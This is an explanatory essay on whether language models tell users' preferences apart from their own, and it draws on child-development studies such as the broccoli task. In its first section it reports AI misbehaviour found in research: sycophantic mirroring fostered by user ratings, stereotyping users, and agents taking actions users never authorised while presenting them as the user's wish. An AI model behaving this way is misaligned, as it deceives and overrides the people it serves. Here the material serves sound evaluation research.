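# Testing whether language models represent others' preferences as distinct from their own

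## What the tests ask and why an assistant might fail them

Tests of preference understanding measure whether an agent can work out what another wants when the two want different things. Developmental psychologists devised them for small children, who at first hand other people the food that the children themselves like. The same question arises for the language models that now answer questions, write letters and buy things for people.

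A model might write short, plain answers when the choice is its own, while one of its users has shown that she likes long, ornate ones. She praised a florid description of a garden and sent back a terse one, asking for more colour. She now wants a description of a hotel for a family newsletter. If the model writes three plain sentences, it may have given her what it would have picked for itself, or it may have gone wrong in a different way, and we can't tell which from those sentences alone.

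### How an assistant comes to have leanings

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further on conversations in which it plays only one participant, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls "the assistant". Much of this training uses human ratings. Usually, the model writes two answers to the same request, a person marks the better one, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The company then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

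The reward model usually gets no information about who the rater was. If seven raters in ten prefer the shorter of two answers, the reward model learns to score the shorter one higher, and training pushes the assistant towards short answers for everybody, including people who agree with the other three. Those three may have had good reasons for their choice. Experts favour technical depth while novices want a link to familiar ideas, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out, and the same person may want one kind of answer when browsing and another when making a critical decision.

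Some reward models favour long answers and others favour short ones, so a given model's preference has to be measured. One might expect them all to favour length, because people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, according to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). But in *One Bias After Another* (2026), only one of five reward models leaned that way on school mathematics problems. That model, built on the older DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 83.7 per cent of the time when it was wordy and 49.5 per cent when it was concise. The other four leaned the opposite way. One built on Llama scored 81.2 per cent when the correct solution was concise and 56.2 per cent when it was wordy. An assistant that prefers brevity is therefore a realistic case.

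Models also show such leanings when no answer is better than another. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 29 aspects of short answers to subjective questions, including length, sound and popularity, and found strong, reproducible preferences for or against some of them.

None of this would matter much if users spelled out what they wanted. They rarely do. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, put the problem in economic terms: a model that buys for someone never observes that person's true preferences and works from proxies such as the prompt, past behaviour and demographic details. OpenAI accordingly tells its assistant to consider "plausible implicit goals and preferences". In one sample exchange a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant says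 that it will assume non-stop flights and asks whether the plan sounds right. More generally, the assistant should assume that users want roughly what an "average, reasonable human being" wants, a default that must give way to explicit or implicit instructions. (This is the wording of October 2025; OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).)

### Matching trials and conflict trials

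A preference is a ranking of options that shows in what an agent says or chooses. When the options are things one can have, such as snacks, psychologists tend to call preferences desires. A model's own preference is the option it consistently picks when asked to choose for itself. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which leaves open whether a model feels anything.

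Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and knowledge, and to predict behaviour from them. *What will you want tomorrow?*, a study of how children and adults predict other people's desires, gives the example of someone who knows that a friend fears dogs and can therefore predict that the friend will not enjoy a dog walk.

Projection means attributing one's own preference to someone else, either without evidence or against it. When an assistant knows nothing about a stranger, its own taste is a reasonable first guess if that taste is ordinary, which it may well be, since many raters shaped it. Once the stranger has shown a different taste, the same guess is an error. Even a reasonable guess becomes risky when the assistant acts on it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically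 fail to distinguish situations in which a user's stated preferences determine an action from those in which they do not. An agent built on such a model may do things the user never authorised and present them as the user's wish.

The children's tasks let one count how often a child projects. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* describes a version in which the child sees pictures of two foods, such as candy and a sandwich, and says which is nicer. Each of four stories then introduces a boy who likes one of the foods, and the child has to say which one he will choose. Two of the stories are matching trials, in which the other person and the test subject prefer the same thing. The other two are conflict trials, in which the evidence shows that the other person prefers something the subject does not.

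Only conflict trials can separate a subject who reads the evidence from one who projects, because projecting also gives the right answer on matching trials. A score that combines the two kinds of trial can therefore mislead. If a model follows the evidence about the other person on a share *u* of trials and answers with its own preference on the rest, it scores 100 per cent on matching trials and *u* on conflict trials. When a fraction *m* of all trials are matching, its total score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*u*. A model that never uses the evidence scores 80 per cent on a test in which four out of five trials are matching. A model that follows the evidence 60 per cent of the time gets the same score on a test with equal numbers of matching and conflict trials.

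Children show this pattern in the best-known task, where toddlers can offer an adult either crackers or broccoli. According to *The Child as Econometrician*, 14- and 18-month-olds did about equally well on matching trials (72 and 75.9 per cent) but very differently on conflict trials (12.5 and 69 per cent). Matching trials are still useful as a control, because a subject who always named the opposite of its own preference would pass every conflict trial but fail the matching ones.

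Benchmarks for assistants have the same problem on a larger scale. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. A second language model, judging personalisation, scored these replies at 1.78 and ordinary ones at 0.81. A model that has a fixed house style or relies on stereotypes can look attentive in the same way.

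Their remedy is to give simulated users random preferences. Each user has a trait that shows in how the user writes, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden table *C* maps traits to preferences, such as a taste for persuasive replies. A user with traits *a* then has preferences *p* = *Ca*. A reply's score is the sum, over a list of qualities, of the user's preference for each quality times the judge's rating of how strongly the reply shows it. The entries of *C* average zero, with positive and negative signs equally likely. If a model ignores the user's history, its replies have no connection with *C*, so each term in the sum averages zero and the expected score is zero, regardless of which qualities the judge tends to rate highly. Using one style for everyone doesn't raise the expected score, because the style clashes with as many users as it suits. Relying on stereotypes doesn't raise it either,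 because enthusiasm goes with a taste for persuasion in one run and a distaste for it in another.

### Four misreadings and their opposite

A failed conflict trial shows that the model did not follow the evidence, but it does not show what the model followed instead, and there are at least four possibilities.

An assistant might fail these tests by projecting its own preferences onto the user. *People will agree what I think* (2024) provides the closest early evidence, reporting that language models show the false consensus effect, the human tendency to overestimate how many others share one's choices. That effect concerns people in general, about whom the model has no particular evidence, so projection is more excusable there. It is little evidence of how a model would treat a user who has made her preferences clear.

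An assistant may also fall back on the popular default, the option that most people would choose. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark PrefEval, tests for this fault. For example, a user says that she dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Jazz attractions are popular there, so a generic answer will tend to go against her wishes. Such items set the user's preference against the popular one but do not establish what the model itself would choose, so a failure does not by itself show projection.

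An assistant might also substitute a stereotype of the user's group for the user's own preferences. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. For each person, they checked whether the model's answers were closer to the centre of that person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The rate was 80.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 83.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 28 per cent for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The comparable rate among humans is about 50 per cent. The models had only a profile, though, and a careful statistician with nothing else to go on would also guess near the middle of the group. When the researchers replaced the profile with a conversation, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4 per cent.

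*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that stereotypes led all three models to assume a user was a different gender from the one the user had stated.

Finally, the assistant may fail to use the evidence. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, placed the preferences of 100 invented users in conversation histories of varying length. Some users stated a preference outright, while others revealed it through complaints and anecdotes over several sessions. Performance dropped as the histories grew longer and the hints less direct. Guo and colleagues also warn against testing predictable preferences, such as a dislike of fast food, because a model can satisfy them by common sense without using any evidence about the user.

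Mirroring occurs when the model changes its own stated preference to agree with the user's. It is the opposite of projection, in which the model replaces the user's preference with its own. In both cases, the model fails to keep the two preferences separate. Training on user ratings can encourage mirroring, since people like agreement. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts OpenAI's finding that an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made ChatGPT more sycophantic, or readier to flatter and agree.

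The hotel description can distinguish all five faults if we suppose that the user is a retired engineer and that most people prefer a friendly description of medium length.

| Fault | What the engineer gets | What gives the fault away |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Short, plain prose | A model that itself favours ornate prose serves her well |
| Popular default | Friendly prose of middling length | Every user gets the same, whatever the model's own preference |
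| Stereotype of the group | Room sizes and technical details | The answer changes when the profile names another profession |
| Failure to use the evidence | No predictable style | The answer comes right once she repeats her liking in the request |
| Mirroring | Long, ornate prose, as she likes | The model now picks long, ornate prose for itself too |

The right-hand column matters most because a single reply seldom shows what caused it. A model that loses track of the evidence may well fall back on its own taste or the popular one. Projection and the popular default are even harder to tell apart, because training on pooled ratings tends to make the model's favourite and the raters' favourite the same. A tester has to look for items on which they differ. Mirroring can't be detected from the reply alone, because the reply is exactly what the engineer wanted. To catch it, the tester has to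 ask for the model's own preference twice, once in a fresh conversation and once after the user has spoken.

A coarser scheme would miss these differences. *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (2026) sorts replies by whether they are factually correct and whether they fit the user's preferences. It labels a correct reply that does not fit "generalization", the behaviour of a generic assistant. The short description, the middling one and the technical one would all get this label, although each needs a different fix.

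### Stating, acting and holding internally

Researchers can ask a model to state what the user would like, give it a task and see whether it acts on that preference, or look inside the model for a representation of the user's preference that is distinct from the model's own. A model that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) comes close to testing the gap between stating and acting. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps a user's preference and request fixed and varies the circumstances, so that the preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other. Eight models picked from four ready-made replies in one task and wrote their own in another. They handled both situations correctly in 23.6 to 66.4 per cent of pairs when picking and in 3.6 to 18.3 per cent when writing. The scoring rules differ, so these rates are not directly comparable.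 A comparison within each model is more informative. On pairs where a model had picked correctly both times, its written answers still followed the preference in both situations 71.8 to 92.2 per cent of the time, even though it should have guided only one.

In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own reply, it began "Skip the urn" and told the user to go to another shop later. The model gave too much weight to a known preference, so this failure is not evidence of projection, but it does show that a model can recognise the right answer and still fail to give it.

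Researchers often examine a model's internal states with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to write down their assumptions about users who wanted personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase, although people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person. The researchers then trained probes to find these assumptions in the models' internal states. When they shifted the states along the directions the probes had found, the amount of sycophancy changed, so the internal assumptions help drive behaviour. The changes mostly matched the researchers' predictions, but the assumption that a user wants objectivity had the opposite effect from the one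 they expected.

They are assumptions about the user, however, and good behaviour cannot show whether the model represents its own preference separately. A model might correctly name the engineer's taste and write to suit it by copying the word "ornate" from an earlier message, without representing the taste as hers. It might also represent her preference as distinct from its own but never use it when writing.

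## How children come to treat other people's desires as separate from their own

Toddlers who see someone crying will often fetch their own favourite toy. This does not show that they have worked out what the other person wants, because a child who assumed that the same things comfort everybody would do the same. *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) reviews several such observations and finds a simple explanation for each. A child who takes away a brother's blanket may understand that the brother wants it, or may only have learned that taking it makes him scream.

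Children's speech is also an unreliable guide. They begin to use words such as "want" at about 18 months, and by their second birthday they talk about different people wanting different things. They don't say that one person wants something another doesn't until about 30 months. They may well understand this before they can say it, but the standard tests all relied heavily on language. Repacholi and Gopnik therefore designed a task in which the child only has to hand over some food.

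### The broccoli task

The researchers recruited 180 children and excluded 21, mostly because they cried or fussed. That left 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Most sat in a high chair across a table from the experimenter. A parent sat slightly behind with a magazine, to look busy if the child turned round for help. The experimenter first played a game of give and take to get the child used to handing things over.

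To establish the child's own preference, she then presented a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli and gave the child 45 seconds to try them. Coders later watched the videotapes without sound, so they could not hear which food the experimenter had liked. They noted what each child ate, played with or threw on the floor, and judged that 93 per cent of the children preferred the crackers.

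Next, the experimenter moved the food out of reach and tasted both kinds herself. She showed pleasure at one and disgust at the other for about ten seconds each, naming the food and exclaiming "Mmm!" or "Eww!" She avoided "yummy" and "yucky", which only some of the children would have known. In the matching condition, she liked the crackers and disliked the broccoli. In the conflict condition, which the paper calls "mismatched", she did the reverse. Each child saw only one condition.

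Finally, she held out her hand, palm up, midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Neither her hand nor her eyes pointed to either food, so the child had to rely on her earlier reactions.

The child then had another 45 seconds to eat, so the researchers could check whether the child's own taste had changed to mirror the adult's. A child who had come to like broccoli because the adult liked it could give the adult broccoli without understanding that tastes differ. Only three children's tastes changed in this way, and 92 per cent of the whole group still preferred the crackers.

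### What the children did

Most of the younger children gave the experimenter nothing. Even after repeated requests, 55 of the 81 14-month-olds had not offered any food, compared with 23 of the 78 18-month-olds. Among those who did respond, 54 per cent of the younger group and 73 per cent of the older group gave her the food she had liked. Almost all of this difference comes from the conflict condition, as the following counts show. (They follow from the percentages and totals in the paper.)

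| Age and condition | Children who gave food | Gave the food the adult liked |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months, matching | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 14 months, conflict | 8 | 1 (12.5%) |
| 18 months, matching | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| 18 months, conflict | 26 | 18 (69%) |

The well-known finding that 14-month-olds offer other people what they themselves like rests on eight children, seven of whom gave crackers. Another 34 children in the same condition, in which the adult's taste differed from the child's, gave nothing. Some may have been shy of a stranger or unwilling to share, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because 81 per cent of the 14-month-olds gave nothing in this condition and only 54 per cent gave nothing when the tastes matched. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of these children had noticed the difference but did not yet know what to make of it. If so, they were not projecting, and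 counting only the children who responded makes 14-month-olds look more egocentric than they are.

Three quarters of the 18-month-olds gave crackers in the matching condition, so they also weren't simply giving away the broccoli to keep the crackers for themselves. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a later battery of tests, has no matching condition. Its experimenter always shows disgust at the food the child prefers and pleasure at the other, so a child who only wants to get rid of the broccoli will pass.

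The two conditions also give a rough estimate of the share of children who used the adult's reactions. Suppose a share *e* of the children give whatever the adult liked, and the rest ignore her reactions and give crackers with probability *c* in both conditions. The proportion correct is then *e* + (1 − *e*)*c* in the matching condition and *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*) in the conflict condition. These add up to 1 + *e*, so *e* is the sum of the two proportions minus one. For the 18-month-olds this gives 0.76 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.45. For the 14-month-olds the result is slightly below zero, so there is no sign that any of them followed the adult's reactions.

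On this estimate, fewer than half of the 18-month-olds who responded used what they had seen, though the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent. The others gave crackers a little over half the time (*c* is about 0.56), which looks more like guessing than projecting their own preference.

Among the 18-month-olds, the older children did better. The researchers split the group at its median age of 18.27 months. Seven of the 14 younger children made the wrong offer in the conflict condition, compared with one of the 12 older children. About 80 per cent of the 18-month-olds did not yet use a word for wanting, and those who did were no better at the task.

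Each child got a single trial, so the results describe groups, not individual children. A child who gave broccoli may have understood what the adult wanted or may have chosen it by chance.

### Before the broccoli task

Much younger infants seem to expect a person to keep wanting the same thing. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes an experiment by Woodward in which infants of five and nine months watched someone reach for one of two toys until the infants were used to it. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the person made the same arm movement towards the other toy than when she reached in a new direction for the original one. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so they had apparently expected her to want the same toy again. The effect was weaker at five months, and it disappeared when a mechanical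 grasping device did the reaching.

Infants also seem to tie a preference to a particular person. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, report that by nine months, infants who have learned what one person prefers do not expect another person to share that preference. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* found the same at 13 months. In that study, infants watched an actor show that they liked one object and ignore another of a different shape. The infants expected the actor to like similar objects in a different colour, but did not expect another person to share the actor's preference.

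The experiments showing that infants of nine or 13 months can keep people's preferences apart never set the infant's own preference against anyone else's, so they contain neither matching nor conflict trials. Their results don't contradict the finding that a 14-month-old hands an adult the wrong food, because an infant may have no expectation about a stranger's taste and still fall back on its own when it has to act. Looking is also easier than giving, because the infant doesn't have to choose between two foods or part with either.

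### How evidence might change a child's mind

Children can also infer what someone wants from subtler signs than disgust or pleasure, such as what the person picks when other things are easier to get. If one in five toys in a box is a duck, someone who picks five times at random will get a duck every time in only about one in 3,000 attempts. Ma and Xu (2011) found that two-year-olds took such non-random picking as a sign that the person's preference differed from their own. When the picks could have been random, or when the box held only that kind of toy, the children kept assuming that the person liked what they themselves liked. Sixteen-month-olds responded the same way, but more weakly.

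The children thus began by assuming that other people shared their desires, and gave up this assumption only when the evidence contradicted it. Repacholi and Gopnik likewise think that children may learn that desires are subjective when their own wishes conflict with other people's. *The Child as Econometrician* turns this idea into a statistical model of how children learn preferences.

A child could learn that tastes differ by watching other people choose between two things. Suppose that if everyone shares the child's tastes, other people will choose its favourite 90 per cent of the time, and that if tastes vary from person to person, they will choose it half the time. Each time someone chooses the other thing, the odds in favour of varied tastes rise by a factor of 5 (0.5/0.1). Each time someone chooses the child's favourite, those odds fall by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5), so it takes nearly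 three matching choices to cancel one that differs. A child who starts out thinking shared tastes 100 times more likely will change its mind after three differing choices in a row, since 5 × 5 × 5 is 125.

If this is roughly right, the change should depend on what a child has seen as well as on its age, and the right experience should make it happen earlier. Doan and colleagues (2015) tested this with infants younger than 18 months. Some infants watched two adults like different objects, while others watched them like the same ones. Each infant then chose whether to give an adult a food that only the infant liked or one that only the adult liked. Infants who had seen the adults disagree tended to give the food the adult liked, while those who had seen them agree tended to give the food they liked themselves.

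### From two years to five

*From simple desires to ordinary beliefs* (Wellman and Woolley, 1990) reports that two-year-olds could use what a story character wanted to predict what the character would do. The children understood that someone who wants a thing will look for it, stop looking once they find it, and be unhappy if they don't.

In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Wellman and Liu (2004) gave 75 children, most of them between three and five, the same set of tasks to rank such abilities by difficulty. In the easiest task, the child first says whether they prefer a carrot or a cookie. The experimenter then explains that a toy figure, Mr Jones, likes the other snack best and does not like the child's choice, and asks which snack Mr Jones will choose.

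| Task | What the child has to grasp | Children who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Someone wants something the child does not | 95% |
| Diverse beliefs | Someone thinks something the child does not, and neither knows who is right | 84% |
| Knowledge access | Someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is in it | 73% |
| False belief about contents | Someone expects the usual contents of a box that holds something else | 59% |
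| Real and apparent emotion | Someone can feel one thing and show another | 32% |

The carrot-and-cookie question is much easier than the broccoli task in one respect, because the experimenter tells the child what Mr Jones likes. The child has to remember and use this information, but does not have to infer it from a facial expression.

A child who wrongly predicts what someone else will choose may be projecting their own preference or may have forgotten the other person's. *Language as a Window to the Mind*, a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing children, used a task that could distinguish the two. In each story, the child predicts whether a boy whose taste is the opposite of the child's will pick ice cream or a tomato, then says whether the boy likes each food. A child who knows that the boy likes tomatoes but still predicts that he will pick the ice cream has not forgotten. However, a child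 fails the story if any of the three answers is wrong, so the scores don't show which error the child made. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* scores its stories in the same way.

Children who can pass such tests still find it harder to reason when points of view conflict. Atance, Rutt and Cassidy (2021) gave preschoolers four tasks, each with a high-conflict and a low-conflict version. The children reasoned better when there was little conflict, and on two of the tasks the gap was wider for younger children. The effect of conflict did not appear to depend on how well a child could hold back an impulsive answer, which suggests that the gap was not narrower for older children simply because they were better at this. On the preferences task alone, the children reasoned better about another person than about themselves.

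### How secure the findings are

Hobbs and Spelke (2015) describe two conflicting bodies of evidence on when children come to understand preferences. Many experiments, including the broccoli task, suggest that children begin to understand subjective desires between the ages of one and two, but the looking experiments seem to find parts of this understanding several months earlier. One way to settle this would be to give the same children both kinds of task and see whether those who do well on one also do well on the other.

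For beliefs, children's results on different kinds of task have not agreed well. Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018), in *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind*, report "disunity in performance across paradigms", in the words of their subtitle. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018), in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, list this study among several that gave the same children looking tasks and interactive tasks about false beliefs, and report that none found a relation between the results. If both kinds of task measured one ability, a child's results on them should have been at least somewhat related.

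Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, who include many of the researchers whose replication attempts failed, describe a replication crisis in research on infants' theory of mind. Of 15 publications that used infants' surprise to test for an understanding of false beliefs, 11 came from a single researcher and her former students. Independent attempts to repeat the results have mostly failed. In one experiment, infants showed the looking pattern that is supposed to reveal an understanding of beliefs even though a toy crane had replaced the person. Adults who saw the crane did not attribute beliefs to it, so the infants may have been responding to something simpler.

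This criticism concerns beliefs and does not refute the findings about preferences. In Woodward's experiment, for instance, a mechanical device did not produce the effect. But the experiments on preferences in the first year use the same measure, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them. The broccoli task requires the child to do something, which makes the result easier to interpret, but it yields no usable result for many of the youngest children. A false-belief task in which infants had to walk over to help an adult had the same problem, and its original version excluded 54 per cent of the children.

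The evidence is strongest for children aged two and older, who in several kinds of task predict other people's actions from desires they do not share. At 18 months, the evidence supports conclusions about children as a group but is weak for any individual child. At 14 months, children rarely give an adult a food that she likes and they don't, but this doesn't establish how many of them assume she shares their tastes.

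### What a correct offer shows

Even if the result is reliable, it doesn't show what the successful children have understood. They may only have linked a face to a food, remembering that the broccoli went with a smile and offering it to see the smile again.

Repacholi and Gopnik considered this objection and gave two replies. The first is that younger children could have done the same and did not. The second is that the children found the disgust more interesting than the pleasure, laughing at it and watching it more closely, so a child who wanted a reaction should have offered the food that caused disgust. The second reply is better, because the first assumes that younger children remember the link between food and reaction as well as older children do and find it just as easy not to offer their own favourite. The experiment tested neither assumption.

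Adding a second adult would be a more direct test. A child who has only linked broccoli with smiling should offer it to anyone who asks, while a child who thinks the first woman wants broccoli has no reason to offer it to someone who has tasted neither food. Repacholi and Gopnik used only one adult, but the looking experiments did introduce a new person, and the infants did not carry the preference over to them. This is evidence against a simple link between an object and a pleasant reaction, to the extent that the looking measure is reliable.

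A child might still have associated this particular woman and this food with that smile, and changing the person could not rule this out. But this explanation becomes less plausible the more a child can predict from knowing what someone wants. Two-year-olds who know this can say what the person will look for, when the person will stop searching and how the person will feel about the outcome, and remembering a smile does not explain all of these predictions.

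Repacholi and Gopnik also considered whether the children thought the adult was only pretending to like broccoli. They doubted it, because she really ate it and then asked for more in a neutral tone. Children who thought she was pretending would also not have known whether to give her the food she pretended to like or the one she really liked. Yet the 18-month-olds did about as well in the conflict condition as in the matching one.

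The most serious objection comes from the psychologist Josef Perner and his colleagues. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) summarise it as the claim that children under four have only a sophisticated notion of what is objectively desirable. On this view, a young child explains what people do by what is good and what brings it about. For example, the child might think that someone opens the window because the room needs air and an open window lets air in. This explanation does not refer to that person's point of view.

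Children could pass the broccoli task without any idea of a subjective point of view. If they thought crackers were good for everyone and broccoli bad for everyone, they should offer everyone crackers, as the few 14-month-olds who responded mostly did. But Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* that a child could think broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas but not for humans, and so make the right offer.

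The simplest form of this explanation fails because the 18-month-olds usually offered crackers to an adult who had liked them, so they must have learned from her reactions what was good for her. A test with two adults who had opposite tastes would show this more clearly, since "good for adults" could not be true of both foods. But Perner's objection still holds if the child thinks in terms of what is good for each person, and no experiment with food preferences alone can rule that out.

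This matters more for deciding what concept the child has than for detecting projection. A child who thinks only about what is good for whom will still give the adult her broccoli, but should have trouble when someone wants a thing that isn't good for anyone, or when two people want things that cannot both happen.

### Wicked wishes and rival wishes

If two runners both want to win a race, one runner's success is the other's failure. To make sense of this, a child has to see that the same result is good from one runner's point of view and bad from the other's, rather than simply good or bad.

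In some experiments, children handled incompatible desires before they could handle false beliefs, while in others they managed both at about the same age. Schünemann and colleagues attribute part of this difference to what the experiments asked children to do. Three-year-olds found it hard to act against an opponent in a competitive game, but they did well when they only had to report what the opponent wanted or when the experimenters simplified the questions.

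Wicked wishes, such as wanting to push another child off a swing, make a cleaner test because the outcome is bad by any ordinary standard and good only from the wisher's point of view. In early studies, children under four said that a character whose wicked wish came true would feel bad, which seemed to support Perner. But the children had to work out an emotion as well as a desire, and that extra step could have caused their errors.

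Schünemann and colleagues removed this step. They tested 61 German children between two and a half and almost five years old. In each trial, a puppet called Tom told the child what a toy monkey should do with something that belonged to a frog. Some wishes were harmless, such as hanging a necklace on a stand, and others were wicked, such as tearing up a painting. The monkey always did something else, such as putting the painting on a shelf, while a screen blocked Tom's view. The experimenter then asked what Tom had wanted the monkey to do. The children also took a standard false-belief test, in which a boy puts his ball in one box, a girl moves it to another while he is away, and the child being tested says where the boy will look first.

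The younger children's results did not fit Perner's view, under which they should have managed the harmless wishes and failed both the wicked ones and the false-belief test. In the younger half of the group, 21 of 31 children passed the wicked trials and only six passed the false-belief test. Sixteen passed the wicked trials while failing the false-belief test, and only one did the opposite. The harmless wishes were no easier than the wicked ones. Of the 30 younger children with usable answers on both kinds, eight passed only the wicked trials and one passed only the harmless ones. Among the older children, about as many passed the false-belief test as the wicked trials.

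Perner's account also implies that children who succeed with wicked wishes should also succeed with false beliefs, since both would depend on a single new ability. The researchers found no such relation after controlling for age.

A defender of Perner could reply that the children only had to remember what Tom had said. That would also explain why they did better with wicked wishes, because tearing up a painting is more memorable than hanging up a necklace. The researchers' partial answer is that the format does not guarantee success. Children fail the same kind of memory task until about four when it asks what someone believed, and in a pilot study their answers correlated closely with their results on the false-belief test. But a child who can repeat Tom's wish may still not understand why it could seem good to Tom. A stronger version of the task would ask the child to predict something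 new, such as which of two monkeys Tom would choose as a helper.

The experiment is evidence against Perner's position, but it tested only children of two and a half and older, so it cannot show that an 18-month-old who hands over broccoli has the same understanding. Children of that age may instead track what is good for each person.

### Why desire comes before belief

Children may understand desires before beliefs, but it is not obvious why they would. To understand either that someone wants candy to be in a box or that someone believes it is there, a child has to think of a situation that may not exist. Yet on Wellman and Liu's scale, nearly all children passed the desire task, while four in ten failed the task about a mistaken belief.

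Perner's symmetry view, set out in Rakoczy (2010), holds that young children are good at ascribing something like desires and something like knowledge, but do not see either as truly subjective before the age of four. On this view, the gap on the scale needs little explanation, because the desire tasks are easier to pass without real understanding. The experiment with wicked wishes is the best evidence against this view, because it used desires that should have required real understanding, and the younger children passed anyway.

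Schünemann and colleagues describe two explanations offered by those who accept that children understand desires before beliefs. One is that people mention desires more often than beliefs when they explain what someone did. If asked why a woman opened the window, most of us would say that she wanted some air. We would not add that she thought opening it would let air in, because everybody takes that for granted. Children may therefore hear and use many more explanations that refer to desires.

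The other explanation is that beliefs, unlike desires, are mistaken if they do not fit the world. We therefore assume that other people's beliefs are true unless we have a reason not to. A child has to suppress that assumption to ascribe a false belief, but not to ascribe an unfulfilled desire. This fits another finding by Burnside and colleagues, that 16-month-olds expected a person who had seen nothing to share the beliefs of a person who had. By nine months, infants no longer make that mistake about preferences.

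In a more formal account, *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) treats a theory of mind as a small programming language whose statements describe what people know, want, choose and think. On this view, a person reasons about a particular situation by writing a short program in the language and running it. A child who lacks a concept has a language without the corresponding statement. The paper's example is memo, a language cognitive scientists use to build models of social reasoning.

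The key difference in memo is between "wants" and "thinks" statements. Suppose a child finds a pencil in a candy box and has to say what a friend who has not looked inside will expect. The programmer writes a "thinks" statement that contains a second description of the box, in which it holds candy. The program keeps this description separate from that of the real box and predicts that the friend will say "candy".

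Chandra and colleagues then remove "thinks", along with a related statement about what someone observes, and call what remains memo-junior. The closest statement a programmer can now write is that the friend knows what is in the box. That gives the friend access to the real contents, so the program predicts "pencil", the same mistake three-year-olds make.

A "wants" statement does not need a second description of the world inside it, because the language computes the possible outcomes from what could happen later in the same program. One can therefore model the broccoli task without "thinks", using an adult who likes one food more than the other, reactions that show which one she prefers, and a child who chooses what to give her. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a child could represent desires before inventing the more complicated structure that beliefs require.

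This answers the puzzle about symmetry. Beliefs and desires both involve situations that may not be real, but a reasoner can access the desired situation without storing a separate copy of the world for each person. The account proves that a system with no means of representing false beliefs can pass the broccoli task, but not that children work this way, and Chandra and colleagues present memo as one candidate among many. They also assume, for the sake of the example, that three-year-olds fail because they cannot represent false beliefs, which is part of what Perner and his critics disagree about.

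The account also explains little about the change between 14 and 18 months. Memo-junior can already represent two people with opposite tastes, so a 14-month-old who projects their own tastes onto others would need an even simpler language, with a single scale of liking for everyone. The broccoli task would measure the step from that language to memo-junior.

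## Children's desire tasks rewritten as stories for language models

A language model that only reads text can't watch someone grimace at a cracker or hand them broccoli, so researchers have to put the broccoli task into words. They have mostly done this by writing short stories followed by multiple-choice questions, although an early benchmark for machines used no language.

### A version without words

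*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several experiments on infants into animations in which simple shapes move around a grid. One test checks whether a machine ties a preference to a particular agent. The machine first watches eight trials in which one shape, the agent, always goes to the same one of two objects, wherever that object is. It then judges how plausible a further trial is. A machine that reasons as infants do should find it unexpected when this agent goes to the other object, but should have little or no expectation about a new agent, whose preferences it has never seen.

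A machine that has only learned which object agents go to will correctly predict the familiar agent's choice, but it will wrongly predict the same choice for the newcomer. The deep-learning models of the time did not show infant-like reasoning on the benchmark.

The animations have the same limitation as the looking experiments they are based on. The machine has no preference between the objects that it could project onto others. A story could in principle avoid this problem, because a writer can include the reader as a character.

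### Twenty questions in ToMBench

For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 questions in Chinese about everyday situations, had GPT-4 translate them into English and checked the translations by hand. They tested ten models from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The questions follow ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), a framework that psychologists developed from tests for young children. It divides the understanding of desires into four abilities. As *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes them, a child has to recognise that people can have conflicting desires, that one person can want several things at once, and that desires affect feelings and actions. The child also has to explain why someone might act against a desire they stated.

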